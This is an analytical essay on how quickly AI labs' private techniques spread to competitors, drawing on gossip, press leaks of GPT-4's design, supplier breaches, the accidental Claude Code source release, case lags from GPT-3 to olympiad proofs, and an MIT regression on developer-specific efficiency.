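In his 2026 post, Buck estimates how much he misses by not working at an AI company. He compares a job at a frontier lab such as OpenAI or Anthropic, with the private information an employee normally gets, to a crystal ball that shows him everything he would otherwise learn over the next n months, including rumours. He thinks the two would be equally useful for learning things that help AI go well if n were 2.5. That is close to the median view of the lab employees he asked, though he isn't very sure of the figure and would like someone to do a proper survey.

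The estimate depends on how well connected the outsider is. Buck has better contacts than most, so someone without them would learn more from working at a lab. His contacts in AI safety usually tell him only what their employers would approve of, but other researchers occasionally volunteer what seem to be important commercial secrets. Employees don't know everything either, because labs restrict access internally. Buck guesses that being a technical employee closes more than half of the knowledge gap between an outsider like him and the company's chief executive.

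He considers three kinds of inside information and thinks knowledge of safety work matters most. Employees know much more than outsiders about the problems that come up in training a model to behave well and how the lab fixes them. His main example is character training, which shapes a model's personality and values. He thinks early knowledge of what new models can do matters less. OpenAI finished the main training of GPT-4 about seven months before releasing it, but competition now pushes companies to release sooner, so employees get less of a head start.

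Buck puts algorithms and architecture last. He doesn't think the labs have much "secret sauce", because open-weight models follow closed ones closely despite having less compute and worse data. He also thinks that even a big technical secret might not matter for safety. In his view, none of the publicly known changes to model architecture since GPT-1 are important for understanding whether a model's goals match its developers' intentions.

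Buck's estimate of 2.5 months doesn't measure the lag in technique between labs, which could be much longer or shorter. If development gets three times cheaper each year, a 2.5-month lead in technique would be equivalent to a compute multiplier of about 1.26. But a private trick that halved the cost of training would hardly count in Buck's estimate, because it would teach him little about safety. Some of what does count, such as how a company's managers react to evidence that a model is misbehaving, has nothing to do with technique. He also compares an outsider with an employee, not the employees of two competing labs.

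One reader who replied to the post thought the comparison undervalues the job, because an employee learns more from running experiments and questioning the people who ran others than from reading every internal document. People do acquire tacit know-how this way, which is one reason gossip can't replace hiring. Another reader pointed out that people who are sure their lab holds the secret to something may ignore outside research on it. A third doubted that character training is so secret, since OpenAI publishes the specification its models are meant to follow.

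One reader disputed the claim that open-weight models are close behind. The reader thought the gap is much wider outside coding and similar tasks, which open labs focus on, and suspected that those labs are less careful to keep test questions out of their training data. But the reader attributed most of the closed labs' lead to compute and agreed that the closed labs have little secret know-how. Buck concedes in a footnote that distillation probably makes the open models' algorithms look better than they are.

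The post also contains one person's direct testimony about rumours. Buck writes that some AI companies are good at tracking rumours about their competitors, and that he often gets "great gossip" about one company from friends at another. But he also writes that, as far as he knows, little non-public information was ever common knowledge across the frontier labs. He has heard that OpenAI wrongly assumed its rivals already knew about its early work on reasoning models. If so, even people inside a lab can overestimate how much has leaked.

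### Why rivals help one another

Engineers in other industries have long shared secrets with competitors, sometimes with their managers' approval. For the chapter *Cooperation Between Rivals*, von Hippel (1988) interviewed managers at 11 American steel minimills, which make steel from scrap instead of iron ore. Ten reported routinely trading know-how they considered proprietary, in some cases with direct competitors. He had added the eleventh, Quanex, because other interviewees told him it behaved differently.

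A trade usually began when an engineer with a problem phoned someone he had met at a conference who worked for another company. The other engineer would consider whether the answer was vital to his own firm and whether the caller might be useful to him one day. If he helped, the caller owed him a favour. Nobody kept accounts, but managers had a clear idea of who was worth trading with. Some firms went further and trained a competitor's workers for free, or sent staff to help it set up unfamiliar equipment.

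To explain why this can pay, von Hippel imagined two firms that each have one private technique of equal value. R is what a technique earns a firm when both firms have it. ΔR is the extra it earns a firm while the other doesn't have it. The first firm's earnings then depend on what both do:

| | The other firm shares | The other firm keeps its secret |
|---|---|---|
| This firm shares | 2R | R |
| This firm keeps its secret | 2R + ΔR | R + ΔR |

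In any single exchange, a firm earns ΔR more by keeping its secret, whatever the other firm does. But firms that deal with each other for years can make sharing conditional on getting something back, so the realistic choice is between both sharing, which earns each firm 2R, and neither sharing, which earns each R + ΔR. Sharing earns more if R is larger than ΔR. If R is $3 million and ΔR is $1 million, each firm earns $6 million when both share and $4 million when neither does. If R is $1 million and ΔR is $3 million, each earns $2 million when both share and $4 million when neither does.

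Von Hippel argued that R is usually the larger, because most know-how isn't vital and a competent firm could work it out with some time and money. One aerospace engineer struggled to make a part from a new composite material until a colleague at a rival firm told him which mould design and temperatures to use. He could have made the part without the advice, but more slowly. Aerospace engineers also reported that they stopped sharing relevant know-how when a big government contract was coming up, because a rival wouldn't have time to rediscover it, and that they started sharing again after the award.

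Individual engineers sometimes misjudge what a secret is worth. One minimill earned an extra $140 a ton for several years because no other mill could roll a particular shape. It apparently lost this advantage when its production staff explained the method to a competitor at a trade association meeting, which infuriated the sales department.

The interviews are good evidence that trading happened, because managers at different firms independently gave detailed and similar accounts, though von Hippel couldn't check what they said about their own firms' trades. The evidence for his explanation is weaker. He called it anecdotal, and pilot interviews found little or no trading in some industries, such as powdered-metal parts manufacturing.

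His conditions probably hold between AI labs for small pieces of know-how. Suppose a researcher's training run keeps failing because of one badly chosen setting. She would find the problem within a week anyway, so a friend at a rival lab who tells her what to look for saves her that week and barely hurts his employer. ΔR also shrinks as more labs learn a technique. If four labs already use it, none of them gains much by keeping it from a fifth, so a technique should get easier to hear about as it spreads.

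The conditions probably don't hold for a technique that could put a lab clearly ahead. Frontier labs release new models every few months, so they are nearly always in the position of an aerospace firm just before a bid. Buck expects gossip to dry up if AI systems start to speed up research dramatically. Von Hippel's reasoning implies the same if a few months' lead becomes more valuable. AI labs are also less permissive than minimills, whose managers knew about the trading and approved of it. AI researchers sign confidentiality agreements and can lose their jobs for sharing know-how.

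A researcher can avoid part of this problem by trading somebody else's secrets. Von Hippel noted that a recipient doesn't care who developed a piece of know-how, so a firm can pass on what it learned in an earlier trade. Gossip about a third lab doesn't harm the speaker's own employer, which may be why Buck hears so much about one company from people at another.

### What the press learned about GPT-4

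An outline of GPT-4's secret design was circulating before the model launched in March 2023. SemiAnalysis, a newsletter on chips and AI, says it described the architecture at a high level that January.

In June 2023 George Hotz, founder of a self-driving company, said that GPT-4 combined eight expert models of 220 billion parameters each. The Decoder's *GPT-4 architecture, datasets, costs and more leaked* (2023) quotes Soumith Chintala, a founder of the widely used AI software PyTorch who worked at Meta at the time, as writing that he might have heard the same. He guessed that "info like this is passed around" but nobody wants to say it out loud.

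On 10 July Patel and Wong (2023) published a longer account, *GPT-4 Architecture, Infrastructure, Training Dataset, Costs, Vision, MoE*, for SemiAnalysis subscribers and said it drew on many sources. Its details soon appeared on Twitter. According to the account, GPT-4 had 16 experts of about 111 billion parameters each and sent each token through two of them, and OpenAI had trained it on about 13 trillion tokens for around $63 million.

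Hotz's version comes to 1.76 trillion parameters and Patel and Wong's to about 1.78 trillion, but they differ by a factor of two on the number of experts. A rival who believed either could conclude that OpenAI had built a very large mixture-of-experts model and that it worked. The rival would still have had to run experiments to learn how many experts to use. DeepSeek's V3 later used far more experts, each much smaller.

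Mixture-of-experts was already public, so the reports revealed only that OpenAI had chosen it. Knowing this could still have saved a competitor from spending a year on a giant model of the older kind, in which every parameter is used for every token. Patel and Wong thought OpenAI kept the architecture secret because others could replicate it, and they expected Google, Meta, Anthropic and several Chinese companies to match GPT-4 soon. They thought OpenAI's lasting advantages were its engineers, its many users and its ability to keep moving ahead.

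OpenAI did not confirm any of these details. The best support for the total came from one of its suppliers.

### Companies that serve several labs

In his keynote at Nvidia's March 2024 conference, chief executive Jensen Huang said OpenAI's latest state-of-the-art model had about 1.8 trillion parameters. A transcript, *Think in Context*, does not show him naming the model, but AIwire's *The Generative AI Future Is Now, Nvidia’s Huang Says* (2024) identifies it as GPT-4. Nvidia sold the chips for such models and was in a good position to know their size. But the press had published the same number eight months earlier, and Huang may have been repeating it.

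Huang also put the compute needed to train the model at 3 to 5 × 10²⁵ operations, a figure any competitor could have used to roughly check the rumours. By the 6 × parameters × tokens rule, a model that used all 1.8 trillion parameters on each of 13 trillion tokens would need about 1.4 × 10²⁶ operations, three to five times Huang's figure. A model that used only two experts of 111 billion parameters each would need about 1.7 × 10²⁵, without counting the parts of the network that every token uses. That is much closer to Huang's figure, so the published numbers are at least roughly consistent with each other.

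Steel firms had the same difficulty with suppliers. Von Hippel found that process equipment suppliers visited minimills to sell, repair and advise, were expert at spotting modifications, and quickly spread the news around the industry. A minimill could refuse visits from competitors but couldn't easily do without its suppliers.

A cloud provider can estimate how much compute a lab's training run used from how many chips the lab rents and for how long. Google rents chips to Anthropic and also competes with it, although its contracts presumably limit how it may use this information. Rental records reveal less about a lab's techniques than about its compute, because they wouldn't show how efficiently the lab used the chips.

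Data contractors learn more about technique. Labs pay them to recruit people who write example answers, grade a model's work or create problems for reinforcement learning. The orders and instructions show which skills a lab is trying to teach and what it counts as a good answer. Scale AI supplied some of the data for fine-tuning GPT-4, according to The Decoder's summary of Patel and Wong's account. Alexandr Wang ran Scale, which knew something about what OpenAI was buying, before he left for Meta. There is no public evidence that he took OpenAI's methods with him.

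The clearest case of a supplier losing control of such material involves Mercor, which recruits experts in fields such as medicine and law to produce training data. Its customers include Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, according to *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI* (Nolan, 2026). In March 2026 hackers planted malicious code in LiteLLM, a free software library for connecting programs to AI services. Mercor confirmed that it was one of thousands of affected organisations. A group calling itself Lapsus$ then claimed to have taken up to four terabytes of Mercor's data.

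Meta paused its work with Mercor indefinitely, according to WIRED's *Meta Pauses Work With Mercor After Data Breach* (2026). OpenAI continued its projects but began investigating whether the breach had exposed its training data. The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) says the exposed material included training methodologies, which is more than the other reporting supports. Reports that the hackers had obtained customers' datasets and project details were unconfirmed when Nolan wrote, and WIRED reported that it was unclear whether the data would help a competitor.

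WIRED's article revealed that Mercor's contractors were working on a Meta project called Chordus to teach models to check their answers against several internet sources. Most labs would already have thought of doing this. The full set of instructions and graded examples would be worth much more, but a US lab that knowingly bought stolen files would be acquiring trade secrets by improper means. That is far riskier than listening to a job candidate, so criminals or labs beyond the reach of US courts seem more likely buyers.

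### The Claude Code release

Anthropic made its own mistake on 31 March 2026, when it published version 2.1.88 of Claude Code with an internal debugging file. The file, a source map, links the compressed program that customers install to the code its developers wrote. Anyone could use it to reconstruct about 512,000 lines of that code, according to TechSpot (2026). InfoQ's *Anthropic Accidentally Exposes Claude Code Source via npm Source Map File* (2026) reports that a security researcher, Chaofan Shou, announced the discovery on X and that people copied the complete code to several public sites within hours. Anthropic confirmed the release and blamed human error in packaging.

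Anthropic accidentally released a file that exposed half a million lines of Claude Code's source code to every competitor at once, far more than could have leaked through conversation. The code is the product's harness, the software around the model that tells it how to use other tools and sets limits on its behaviour. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool’s source code*, notes that some of the product's abilities come from the harness and that a competitor could use the code to improve its own. RAND counts harnesses among algorithmic insights, so this was an unusually complete loss of know-how.

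The release did not include Claude's weights, and a harness reveals little about how Anthropic trained the model. A rival could copy how the software divides up a task or words its instructions and still get worse results, because its own model may respond differently. Engineers could study the ideas freely, but a company that pasted the code into a product would risk a copyright claim.

Nolan also reports that a few days earlier Anthropic had left close to 3,000 files open to the public. One was a draft announcement of a model larger and more capable than Opus, then Anthropic's biggest. Rivals could learn from the draft that Anthropic considered a bigger model worth the cost, which is useful to know when planning a training run, though Anthropic would have announced the model eventually.

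The March release was the second time Claude Code's source had become public. An early version exposed its code in February 2025, before Anthropic took it down. A competitor who kept both copies could see what Anthropic had changed in the thirteen months between them.

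## How long particular breakthroughs stayed private

The Claude Code release has an exact date, but most know-how reaches rivals without one. To measure a lag, an outsider must know when a lab first used a technique and when a rival did, and companies rarely announce either. The public record usually contains some of these five dates: the first internal use, the first outside hint, the public release, the first rival match and the first published recipe.

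How long a breakthrough stayed private depends on whether the count starts at first use or at release. Suppose a lab starts using a technique in January and releases a product in October, and a rival matches it in December. The lag from first use is eleven months, which is how long the lab had something that a merger partner lacked. The lag from release is only two months, which measures how fast a competent rival catches up after seeing the result.

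### Reasoning models

OpenAI's o1, the first widely used reasoning model, has a well-documented history. In November 2023, just after OpenAI's board dismissed and reinstated chief executive Sam Altman, Reuters reported that the company had a project called Q* that could solve certain mathematical problems (RNZ, *OpenAI's latest breakthrough a threat to humanity, board heard*, 2023). An unnamed source said Q* did maths at the level of grade-school students, but that the results had made researchers very optimistic.

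Reuters also reported that staff had warned the board about the discovery in a letter. According to The Decoder, a source told The Verge that the board never received one. The Information also reported the breakthrough, so there is stronger evidence for the project than for the letter. The day before he was fired, Altman told a summit that OpenAI had pushed back the frontier of discovery "in the last couple weeks". If he meant Q*, the important results were very recent.

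In July 2024 Reuters reported that Q* had been renamed Strawberry. Two people said they had seen demonstrations of it earlier that year, according to TechCentral. Axios' *OpenAI nears "reasoning"-capable AI* (2024) says that rumours of a major breakthrough had spread widely even before Altman's dismissal. On 12 September OpenAI released o1, which its staff had known as Strawberry, according to Metz (2024).

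Buck writes that OpenAI kept o1 secret for ten months. Journalists had reported the project's existence, under the name Q*, but how it worked and how good it was stayed private. The rumours were a poor guide to both. The reported result on grade-school mathematics sounded modest because GPT-4 could already solve about nine in ten problems in a standard set of such questions. Outsiders guessed from the name that Q* combined Q-learning, a form of reinforcement learning, with A*, a classic search algorithm.

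OpenAI's announcement of o1 was much more useful to rivals. The company said it had used large-scale reinforcement learning to teach the model to reason in writing, and that results kept improving with more training and more time to think. It also published several full examples of the model's reasoning. Rivals then knew the general method and that it worked, and lacked only the training details and some of the skill needed to reproduce it.

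DeepSeek released a preview of a reasoning model on 20 November 2024, ten weeks after OpenAI released o1-preview, and said that it matched o1-preview on two mathematics benchmarks. Alibaba released a reasoning model about a week later, and Google released one in December. On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek released R1 and published its training recipe. Moonshot published a similar recipe the same week. Neither recipe used a search procedure or rewards for each step, and neither lab could have copied the other in a few days. OpenAI has not published its recipe.

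Release dates may overstate how long labs take to reproduce a rival's method. Epoch AI repeats a word-of-mouth claim that Anthropic reimplemented the method behind o1 within about two weeks of its announcement. Epoch AI finds this believable, but there is no public confirmation. Anthropic's first public reasoning model came out in late February 2025, so if the claim is true, Anthropic had the method for about five months before releasing a model that used it. Two weeks is very little time to build a reinforcement learning system for a large model, so Anthropic would have needed most of the parts already.

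The claim fits the rumour Buck passed on, that OpenAI wrongly assumed its rivals already knew about this work. In both accounts, rivals had the staff, chips and software to use the method but hadn't realised how much they would gain from it. That would explain why no rival released a comparable model in the ten months before o1 and why several did soon afterwards.

DeepSeek, however, had been working in this direction before o1, and had published GRPO in February 2024. Nobody outside the company can say how much sooner R1 appeared because of o1. Even inside OpenAI, not everyone was convinced of the approach before seeing results. Hunter Lightman, one of o1's researchers, told Sequoia Capital, a venture capital firm, that he had started with less conviction than his colleague Noam Brown but became more convinced when he read outputs in which the model approached problems in a new way.

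Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek used about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train R1, and speculatively puts o1 at 4 × 10²⁵. The tenfold gap comes mostly from the base models. The o1 figure assumes that OpenAI started from GPT-4o and spent relatively little compute on the reasoning stage. DeepSeek built R1 on V3, which has 37 billion active parameters and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. By the usual rule, training V3 alone took 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. The estimates therefore can't show whose reinforcement learning was more efficient, but they suggest that a lab with a much smaller training run could make this kind of reasoning training work within months.

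### AlphaFold 2 and RoseTTAFold

AlphaFold 2 is a clearer test of how far a team can get without another lab's full method. DeepMind used it in the summer of 2020 to predict protein shapes for CASP14, a scientific contest. The organisers announced its outstanding results that November, but DeepMind did not publish the full method until 15 July 2021. Within seven months of the announcement, a small academic team had built a similar system, RoseTTAFold, and its paper came out the same day as DeepMind's.

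According to Epoch AI, the academics knew that AlphaFold 2 used attention, took in the aligned sequences of related proteins, and predicted the structure in a single trained system. They also knew that one component was equivariant, which means that rotating the input rotates the prediction in the same way. They did not know the specific architecture, the loss functions or the innovations in training.

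Epoch AI compared the two systems by how closely their predicted shapes for the contest's proteins matched the measured ones. RoseTTAFold scored 80.3% and AlphaFold 2 scored 90.2%, so RoseTTAFold was about twice as far from a perfect score. These numbers are approximate because Epoch AI read them off a published chart.

RoseTTAFold may also have used less compute. Its developers trained it for four weeks on 64 chips. Epoch AI estimates that this took about 1.4 × 10²¹ operations, assuming the chips ran at 30% of their theoretical speed. Its estimate for AlphaFold 2 is 3 × 10²¹. More training might have closed part of the ten-point gap, so the secret details may not explain all of it. After DeepMind published its method and code, a group led from Columbia University retrained AlphaFold 2 from scratch and matched the original's accuracy in 2022.

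The academics knew more about AlphaFold 2 than DeepSeek could know about o1, because DeepMind had outlined its system to other scientists at the contest.

### GPT-3 and its successors

The most careful measurements of a lag concern GPT-3, the 175-billion-parameter model that OpenAI published in May 2020. For Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, Ben Cottier traced nine models, including GPT-3, and consulted about 30 experts.

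OpenAI probably finished training GPT-3 in October 2019. Cottier estimates that it held back the paper for about four months beyond the time it needed to test the model and write up the results. DeepMind finished a better model, the 280-billion-parameter Gopher, in December 2020, seven months after the GPT-3 paper and about fourteen months after OpenAI probably finished GPT-3. DeepMind didn't publish Gopher until December 2021, so judging its progress by its papers would have overestimated its lag behind OpenAI by a year.

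The first successful replication of GPT-3 itself did not come until May 2022, when Meta released OPT-175B. It was about 2% less accurate than GPT-3 on average across 14 benchmarks. Cottier estimates that the final training run cost Meta $1.7 million in compute, about a seventh of the $12 million for GPT-3. Meta's newer chips could be up to six times as efficient, so better techniques and software may have reduced the cost by a factor of as little as 1.2.

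Google and DeepMind already had the engineers, text and compute to build a model like GPT-3. Cottier concludes that they had not realized how useful such models were, or how predictable the benefits of scale were, until OpenAI's paper showed them. For companies with fewer resources, the main obstacle was compute, followed by expertise.

Training details helped replicators less than the insight itself did. Cottier estimates that publishing all the numerical settings of a GPT-3-like model saves a replicator 8% of the total compute cost, with a 90% confidence interval of 1% to 20%. The lack of public training code delayed EleutherAI, an independent research collective, by about two months, but Meta by only about two weeks. EleutherAI ended up with a much smaller model than GPT-3.

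Other labs might have reached the insight without OpenAI's papers. DeepMind had started scaling up its language models before GPT-3 came out, though one of its researchers told Cottier that GPT-3 "did add an organizational push". Cottier estimates that without the papers on GPT-3 and its scaling laws, another developer would have taken six months to discover either, with a 90% interval of 1 to 18 months. The interval is wide because there is little evidence. He also excluded leaks by staff because they didn't seem to have been relevant, although any outside researcher would find it hard to notice a leak between labs.

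### Chinchilla

In March 2022, DeepMind published its Chinchilla result, that model size and training text should grow in equal proportion. Cottier estimates that following it cuts the compute needed to match GPT-3 to roughly a third. According to Buck, people at OpenAI and Anthropic already knew the result, so their lag behind DeepMind was zero or negative.

Public information about GPT-4 weakly suggests that OpenAI knew to train on more text per parameter before DeepMind published that finding. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on about 300 billion tokens, fewer than two per parameter. By Patel and Wong's leaked figures, it trained GPT-4 on about 13 trillion, or roughly seven per parameter. GPT-4's main training finished around August 2022, so if it took three months, it began in about May, only weeks after DeepMind's paper. Gathering that much text and testing the new proportions would normally take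 longer. However, the GPT-4 figures are unconfirmed, and the best ratio may differ for a mixture-of-experts model.

OpenAI and Anthropic could have found the result on their own. DeepMind attributed part of its disagreement with OpenAI's 2020 formulas to how OpenAI had scheduled the size of the parameter updates in its test runs. A lab that carefully repeated the tests before an expensive run could have noticed the problem. But someone could also have told them the result in a few seconds, since most of it is "use a smaller model and much more text". The public record doesn't show which happened.

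Google seems not to have benefited from the Chinchilla result in time, although it and DeepMind had the same parent company, Alphabet. About a week after the Chinchilla paper, Google published PaLM, a model with 540 billion parameters trained on 780 billion tokens. PaLM's ratio was about 1.4 tokens per parameter, compared with 20 for Chinchilla. Google's researchers may have learned of the result too late to change the run. Meta released LLaMA eleven months after DeepMind's paper, using proportions similar to Chinchilla's. Its largest version had 65 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens.

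### Proofs at the Mathematical Olympiad

On 19 July 2025 OpenAI said that an experimental model had solved five of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, which was enough for a gold medal. Two days later Google DeepMind announced the same score for a version of Gemini. The contest asks for written proofs, which a program can't easily check, so rewarding a model only for right final answers isn't enough.

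OpenAI's team had begun preparing a model for the contest only a few months earlier, according to Scientific American. In Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*, the researchers describe general techniques, including reinforcement learning on tasks that are hard to verify and using more compute when the model answers. Neither company published its detailed methods, and these descriptions are too broad to show whether Google used the same ones.

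The announcements came two days apart, too short a time for one lab to copy the other. Google had also earned a silver-medal score a year earlier with a system that wrote proofs in a formal language, so it was already working on the problem. But the contest determined when both labs announced, so one may have had its method months before the other without anyone outside knowing.

In November 2025, DeepSeek published the recipe for DeepSeekMath-V2, a model it said also reached gold-medal level on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad problems. It trained one model to grade proofs and used the grades to reward another for writing them. This open equivalent came about four months after OpenAI announced its result. The spread of published techniques is easier to date. Zhipu released a model with DeepSeek's sparse attention less than five months after DeepSeek published the technique.

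### Leaks, rediscovery and knowing that it works

A rival may get the same technique through a leak or find it independently. It may also learn only that the technique works, and then put much more effort into finding it. Epoch AI calls this a "four minute mile" effect. Roger Bannister ran the first sub-four-minute mile in May 1954, and John Landy ran another 46 days later.

When experiments take a lot of compute, seeing a competitor use a method can strongly affect whether a lab tries it. Suppose an experiment would use 10 units of compute and save the lab 40 if the method worked. If the lab puts the chance of success at 10%, it expects to save 4 units, so it declines. If a competitor then releases a product that uses the method, the lab may raise its estimate to 60%. It now expects to save 24 units, so it runs the experiment, although nobody has leaked anything.

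Dates help to separate these explanations. If several rivals match a technique soon after its public release, as with reasoning models, they probably learned something important from the release. If a rival has the technique before publication, as OpenAI and Anthropic reportedly did with Chinchilla, either the technique leaked or the rival rediscovered it. Dates can't show which. Better evidence of copying would be two labs using the same arbitrary setting, one the second lab would be unlikely to choose on its own, but closed labs don't disclose their settings.

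A lab can also rediscover a method partly through its own work and partly because it knows a rival has succeeded. DeepSeek had GRPO before o1 came out, and DeepMind had begun scaling up its models before GPT-3, so both teams were already close when they heard the news.

### The lags side by side

Secrets also spread quickly in older industries. In a 1985 study of 100 American firms, the economist Mansfield found that rivals generally learned of a firm's development decisions within 12 to 18 months, and of the detailed nature and operation of a new product or process within about a year. OpenAI's Q* is only one case, but the work reached the press much sooner than those firms' plans reached their rivals, possibly within weeks of the important results. A public recipe for a comparable model took at least 14 months, so OpenAI kept its methods secret for about as long as those firms did.

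Mansfield measured when information reached rivals, so his figures should be shorter than the time rivals took to use it. Citations give much longer lags. *How Rapidly Does Science Leak Out?* finds that the most common lag between firms was 3.3 years for science and 4.8 years for technology. But a citation appears only after the citing researchers have finished and published their own work, well after they first learned of the idea.

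The dates for the AI cases are as follows.

| Technique | First internal use | First outside hint | Public release | First known rival match | Published recipe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | Probably October 2019 | January 2020, OpenAI's scaling laws | May 2020 | December 2020, Gopher | May 2020, without the code |
| AlphaFold 2 | Summer 2020 at the latest | November 2020 | July 2021 | By mid-2021, RoseTTAFold, with lower accuracy | July 2021 |
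| Chinchilla | Before March 2022 | None known | March 2022 | Before publication, at OpenAI and Anthropic (Buck's unsourced claim); February 2023, Meta | March 2022 |
| Reasoning models | November 2023 at the latest | November 2023 | September 2024 | September 2024, Anthropic (word of mouth); November 2024, DeepSeek | January 2025, by DeepSeek |
| Olympiad proofs | Probably spring 2025 | None known | July 2025, announcement only | July 2025, Google DeepMind | November 2025, by DeepSeek |
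| Sparse attention | Unknown | None known | September 2025 | February 2026, Zhipu | September 2025 |

These cases are a biased sample because they leave out techniques that are still private. Suppose a lab has ten secrets. Five become public after six months, and the other five are still private after four years. An outsider who sees only the first five would report an average lag of six months, although the real average is at least 27 months.

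By contrast, a lag that ends with a rival's public model may be too long, because rivals can match a technique internally long before they release anything, as DeepMind did with Gopher. The lags below are best read as a history of famous techniques, which many competitors had strong reasons to copy.

| Technique | Lag from first use | Lag from release or announcement | Channel that seems to have carried it |
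|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | About 14 months | 7 months | OpenAI's papers, which showed that scale paid off; DeepMind's own earlier work |
| AlphaFold 2 | About a year, for a weaker match | 7 months | Knowing that it worked, plus an outline of the design |
| Chinchilla | None, if Buck is right; over 11 months for Meta | 11 months for Meta | Leak or rediscovery at OpenAI and Anthropic; the paper at Meta |
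| Reasoning models | At least 12 months to DeepSeek's preview | 10 weeks; two weeks by word of mouth | Knowing that it worked, plus rivals' own earlier work |
| Olympiad proofs | Unknown | 2 days to Google; 4 months to an open recipe | Probably independent work |
| Sparse attention | Unknown | Under 5 months | DeepSeek's technical report and open weights |

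## How much of the difference between labs is private technique

Researchers can measure how long a technique took to spread between labs only if it became public. To estimate what labs still keep private, they compare finished models. If two labs use the same amount of compute at the same time and one gets a better model, the difference must come from technique, data or luck.

### The MIT regression

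Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, made this comparison for 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. The three MIT researchers took most of their scores from a public leaderboard on Hugging Face and added closed models from other sources. As their measure of capability they used MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of hard multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects, corrected for guessing. They calculated each model's compute C by the usual rule, 6 × parameters × tokens, and fitted this equation:

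ln(y / (1 − y)) = constant + 0.79 log₁₀ C + period + developer + model

Here y is the share of questions the model gets right. The left side is the log-odds of a right answer, which is 0 for a score of 50% and about 1.39 for a score of 80%. Ten times as much compute adds 0.79, enough to take a model from 50% to about 69%. The period term covers improvements that all developers share, the developer term covers a company's lasting advantage over others, and the model term covers whatever remains. The researchers estimated separate developer terms for ten companies, measured against a group of small developers.

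To turn a developer term into a compute multiplier, they asked how much extra compute would raise the score by the same amount. If the term is v, the multiplier M has to satisfy 0.79 log₁₀ M = v, so

M = 10^(v / 0.79)

DeepSeek's term is 0.282. Dividing by 0.79 gives about 0.36, and 10^0.36 is about 2.3, so DeepSeek's models score as well as a small developer's models would with 2.3 times the compute. The same calculation gives 60.5x for Microsoft and about 61x for Nvidia, the highest of the ten. The period term, converted the same way, gives an improvement of 7.5x that everyone shared between the first period (to September 2023) and the last (from July 2024).

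Mertens and colleagues then used a Shapley decomposition to divide up the differences in scores. This method adds compute, period and developer to the equation in every possible order and averages how much each improves the fit. Across all 809 models, compute explains 32% of the variation, the developer 14% and shared progress over time roughly 7%. The remaining 47% is specific to individual models. In narrower samples, such as the larger models of major developers, the developer's share rises to as much as 34%.

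Models from the same developer also differ widely. After accounting for compute, period and developer, the researchers found that a model at the 90th percentile uses compute 41 times as efficiently as one at the 10th. On a mathematics benchmark, the ratio is 186. Some of the difference reflects purpose, since a company may tune one model for mathematics and another for conversation. But a spread this large is hard to reconcile with the idea that each lab has a method that reliably produces efficient models.

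In their best-known result, the researchers attribute 80–90% of performance at the frontier to compute. They compared Meta's Llama 2 70B, the top model of the first period, with OpenAI's GPT-4.5, the top model of the last. They also compared Google's Flan-UL2, the smallest early model from a major developer to score above 15%, with a later model, Nvidia's Minitron 4B.

| Change in log-odds due to | Best model: Llama 2 70B (30.2%) to GPT-4.5 (84.6%) | Smallest model above 15%: Flan-UL2 (16.6%) to Minitron 4B (18.0%) |
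|---|---|---|
| Compute | +2.9 | −1.4 |
| Shared progress | +0.7 | +0.7 |
| Developer | +0.3 | +0.8 |
| Individual model | −1.3 | 0.0 |
| Total | +2.5 | +0.1 |

The researchers estimate that GPT-4.5 used about 5,000 times as much compute as Llama 2 70B, which alone accounts for more than the whole improvement. Minitron 4B used about one-fiftieth as much compute as Flan-UL2, and shared progress and developer effects made up for the smaller amount of compute in roughly equal parts. The researchers conclude that private technique matters more for making small models efficient than for making frontier models more capable.

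This result describes how frontier models improved over two years in which compute grew enormously. It doesn't show that compute explains 80–90% of the difference between two rival labs at one moment, when their compute may be similar. Suppose Lab A uses twice as much compute as Lab B and has private techniques worth another 2x. Private technique would then explain half of the difference between them, even if both labs had reached their current level mainly by adding compute.

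### What the developer effects contain

For a merger, the multipliers of the frontier labs relative to one another matter most. Mertens and colleagues published the developer terms for three samples that include these labs, and the formula above gives the relative multipliers. This table sets Anthropic to 1 in every column, so a value of 2 means that a company used compute twice as efficiently as Anthropic.

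| Developer | All 809 models | 122 models from major developers | The larger 61 of those models |
|---|---|---|---|
| xAI | 1.5 | 1.1 | 2.9 |
| OpenAI | 1.2 | 1.1 | 1.8 |
| Google | 0.72 | 1.4 | 0.44 |
| DeepSeek | 0.26 | 0.60 | 0.42 |
| Meta | 0.55 | 0.62 | 0.06 |

OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI are close together in the first two columns and further apart in the third. Google is the most efficient company in the second column but well behind Anthropic in the other two. The rankings change so much with the sample that they are a poor guide to which lab has the better private techniques.

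The statistical errors are also large. OpenAI's multiplier over small developers is about 10x, but the range within one standard error is 1.4x to almost 80x. Much of this uncertainty probably affects OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI alike, because it comes from comparing their huge models with much smaller ones. The ratios between the three labs may therefore be more reliable than their ratios to other developers.

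The three labs keep their training compute secret, so Mertens and colleagues used estimates from LifeArchitect.ai, a website that tracks AI models. Any error in an estimate carries over to the multiplier. If the estimate for a lab is three times too high, the lab looks three times less efficient than it is. An error of that size would be larger than any difference between the three labs in the first column.

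xAI shows how much this could matter. The regression makes it the most efficient of the frontier labs, whereas Epoch AI thinks Grok 3 and Grok 4 were probably inefficient for their size. Grok 4 came out after the study's data end, so the two judgements don't cover quite the same models. Still, one explanation is that the study's estimates of xAI's compute are too low.

DeepSeek's 2.3x multiplier is also surprising, because it is the lowest of the ten companies and DeepSeek is famous for efficiency. The parameter count may be partly responsible. Using DeepSeek-V3's 671 billion total parameters in the formula, instead of its 37 billion active ones, overstates its training compute by a factor of about 18 and makes DeepSeek look that much less efficient.

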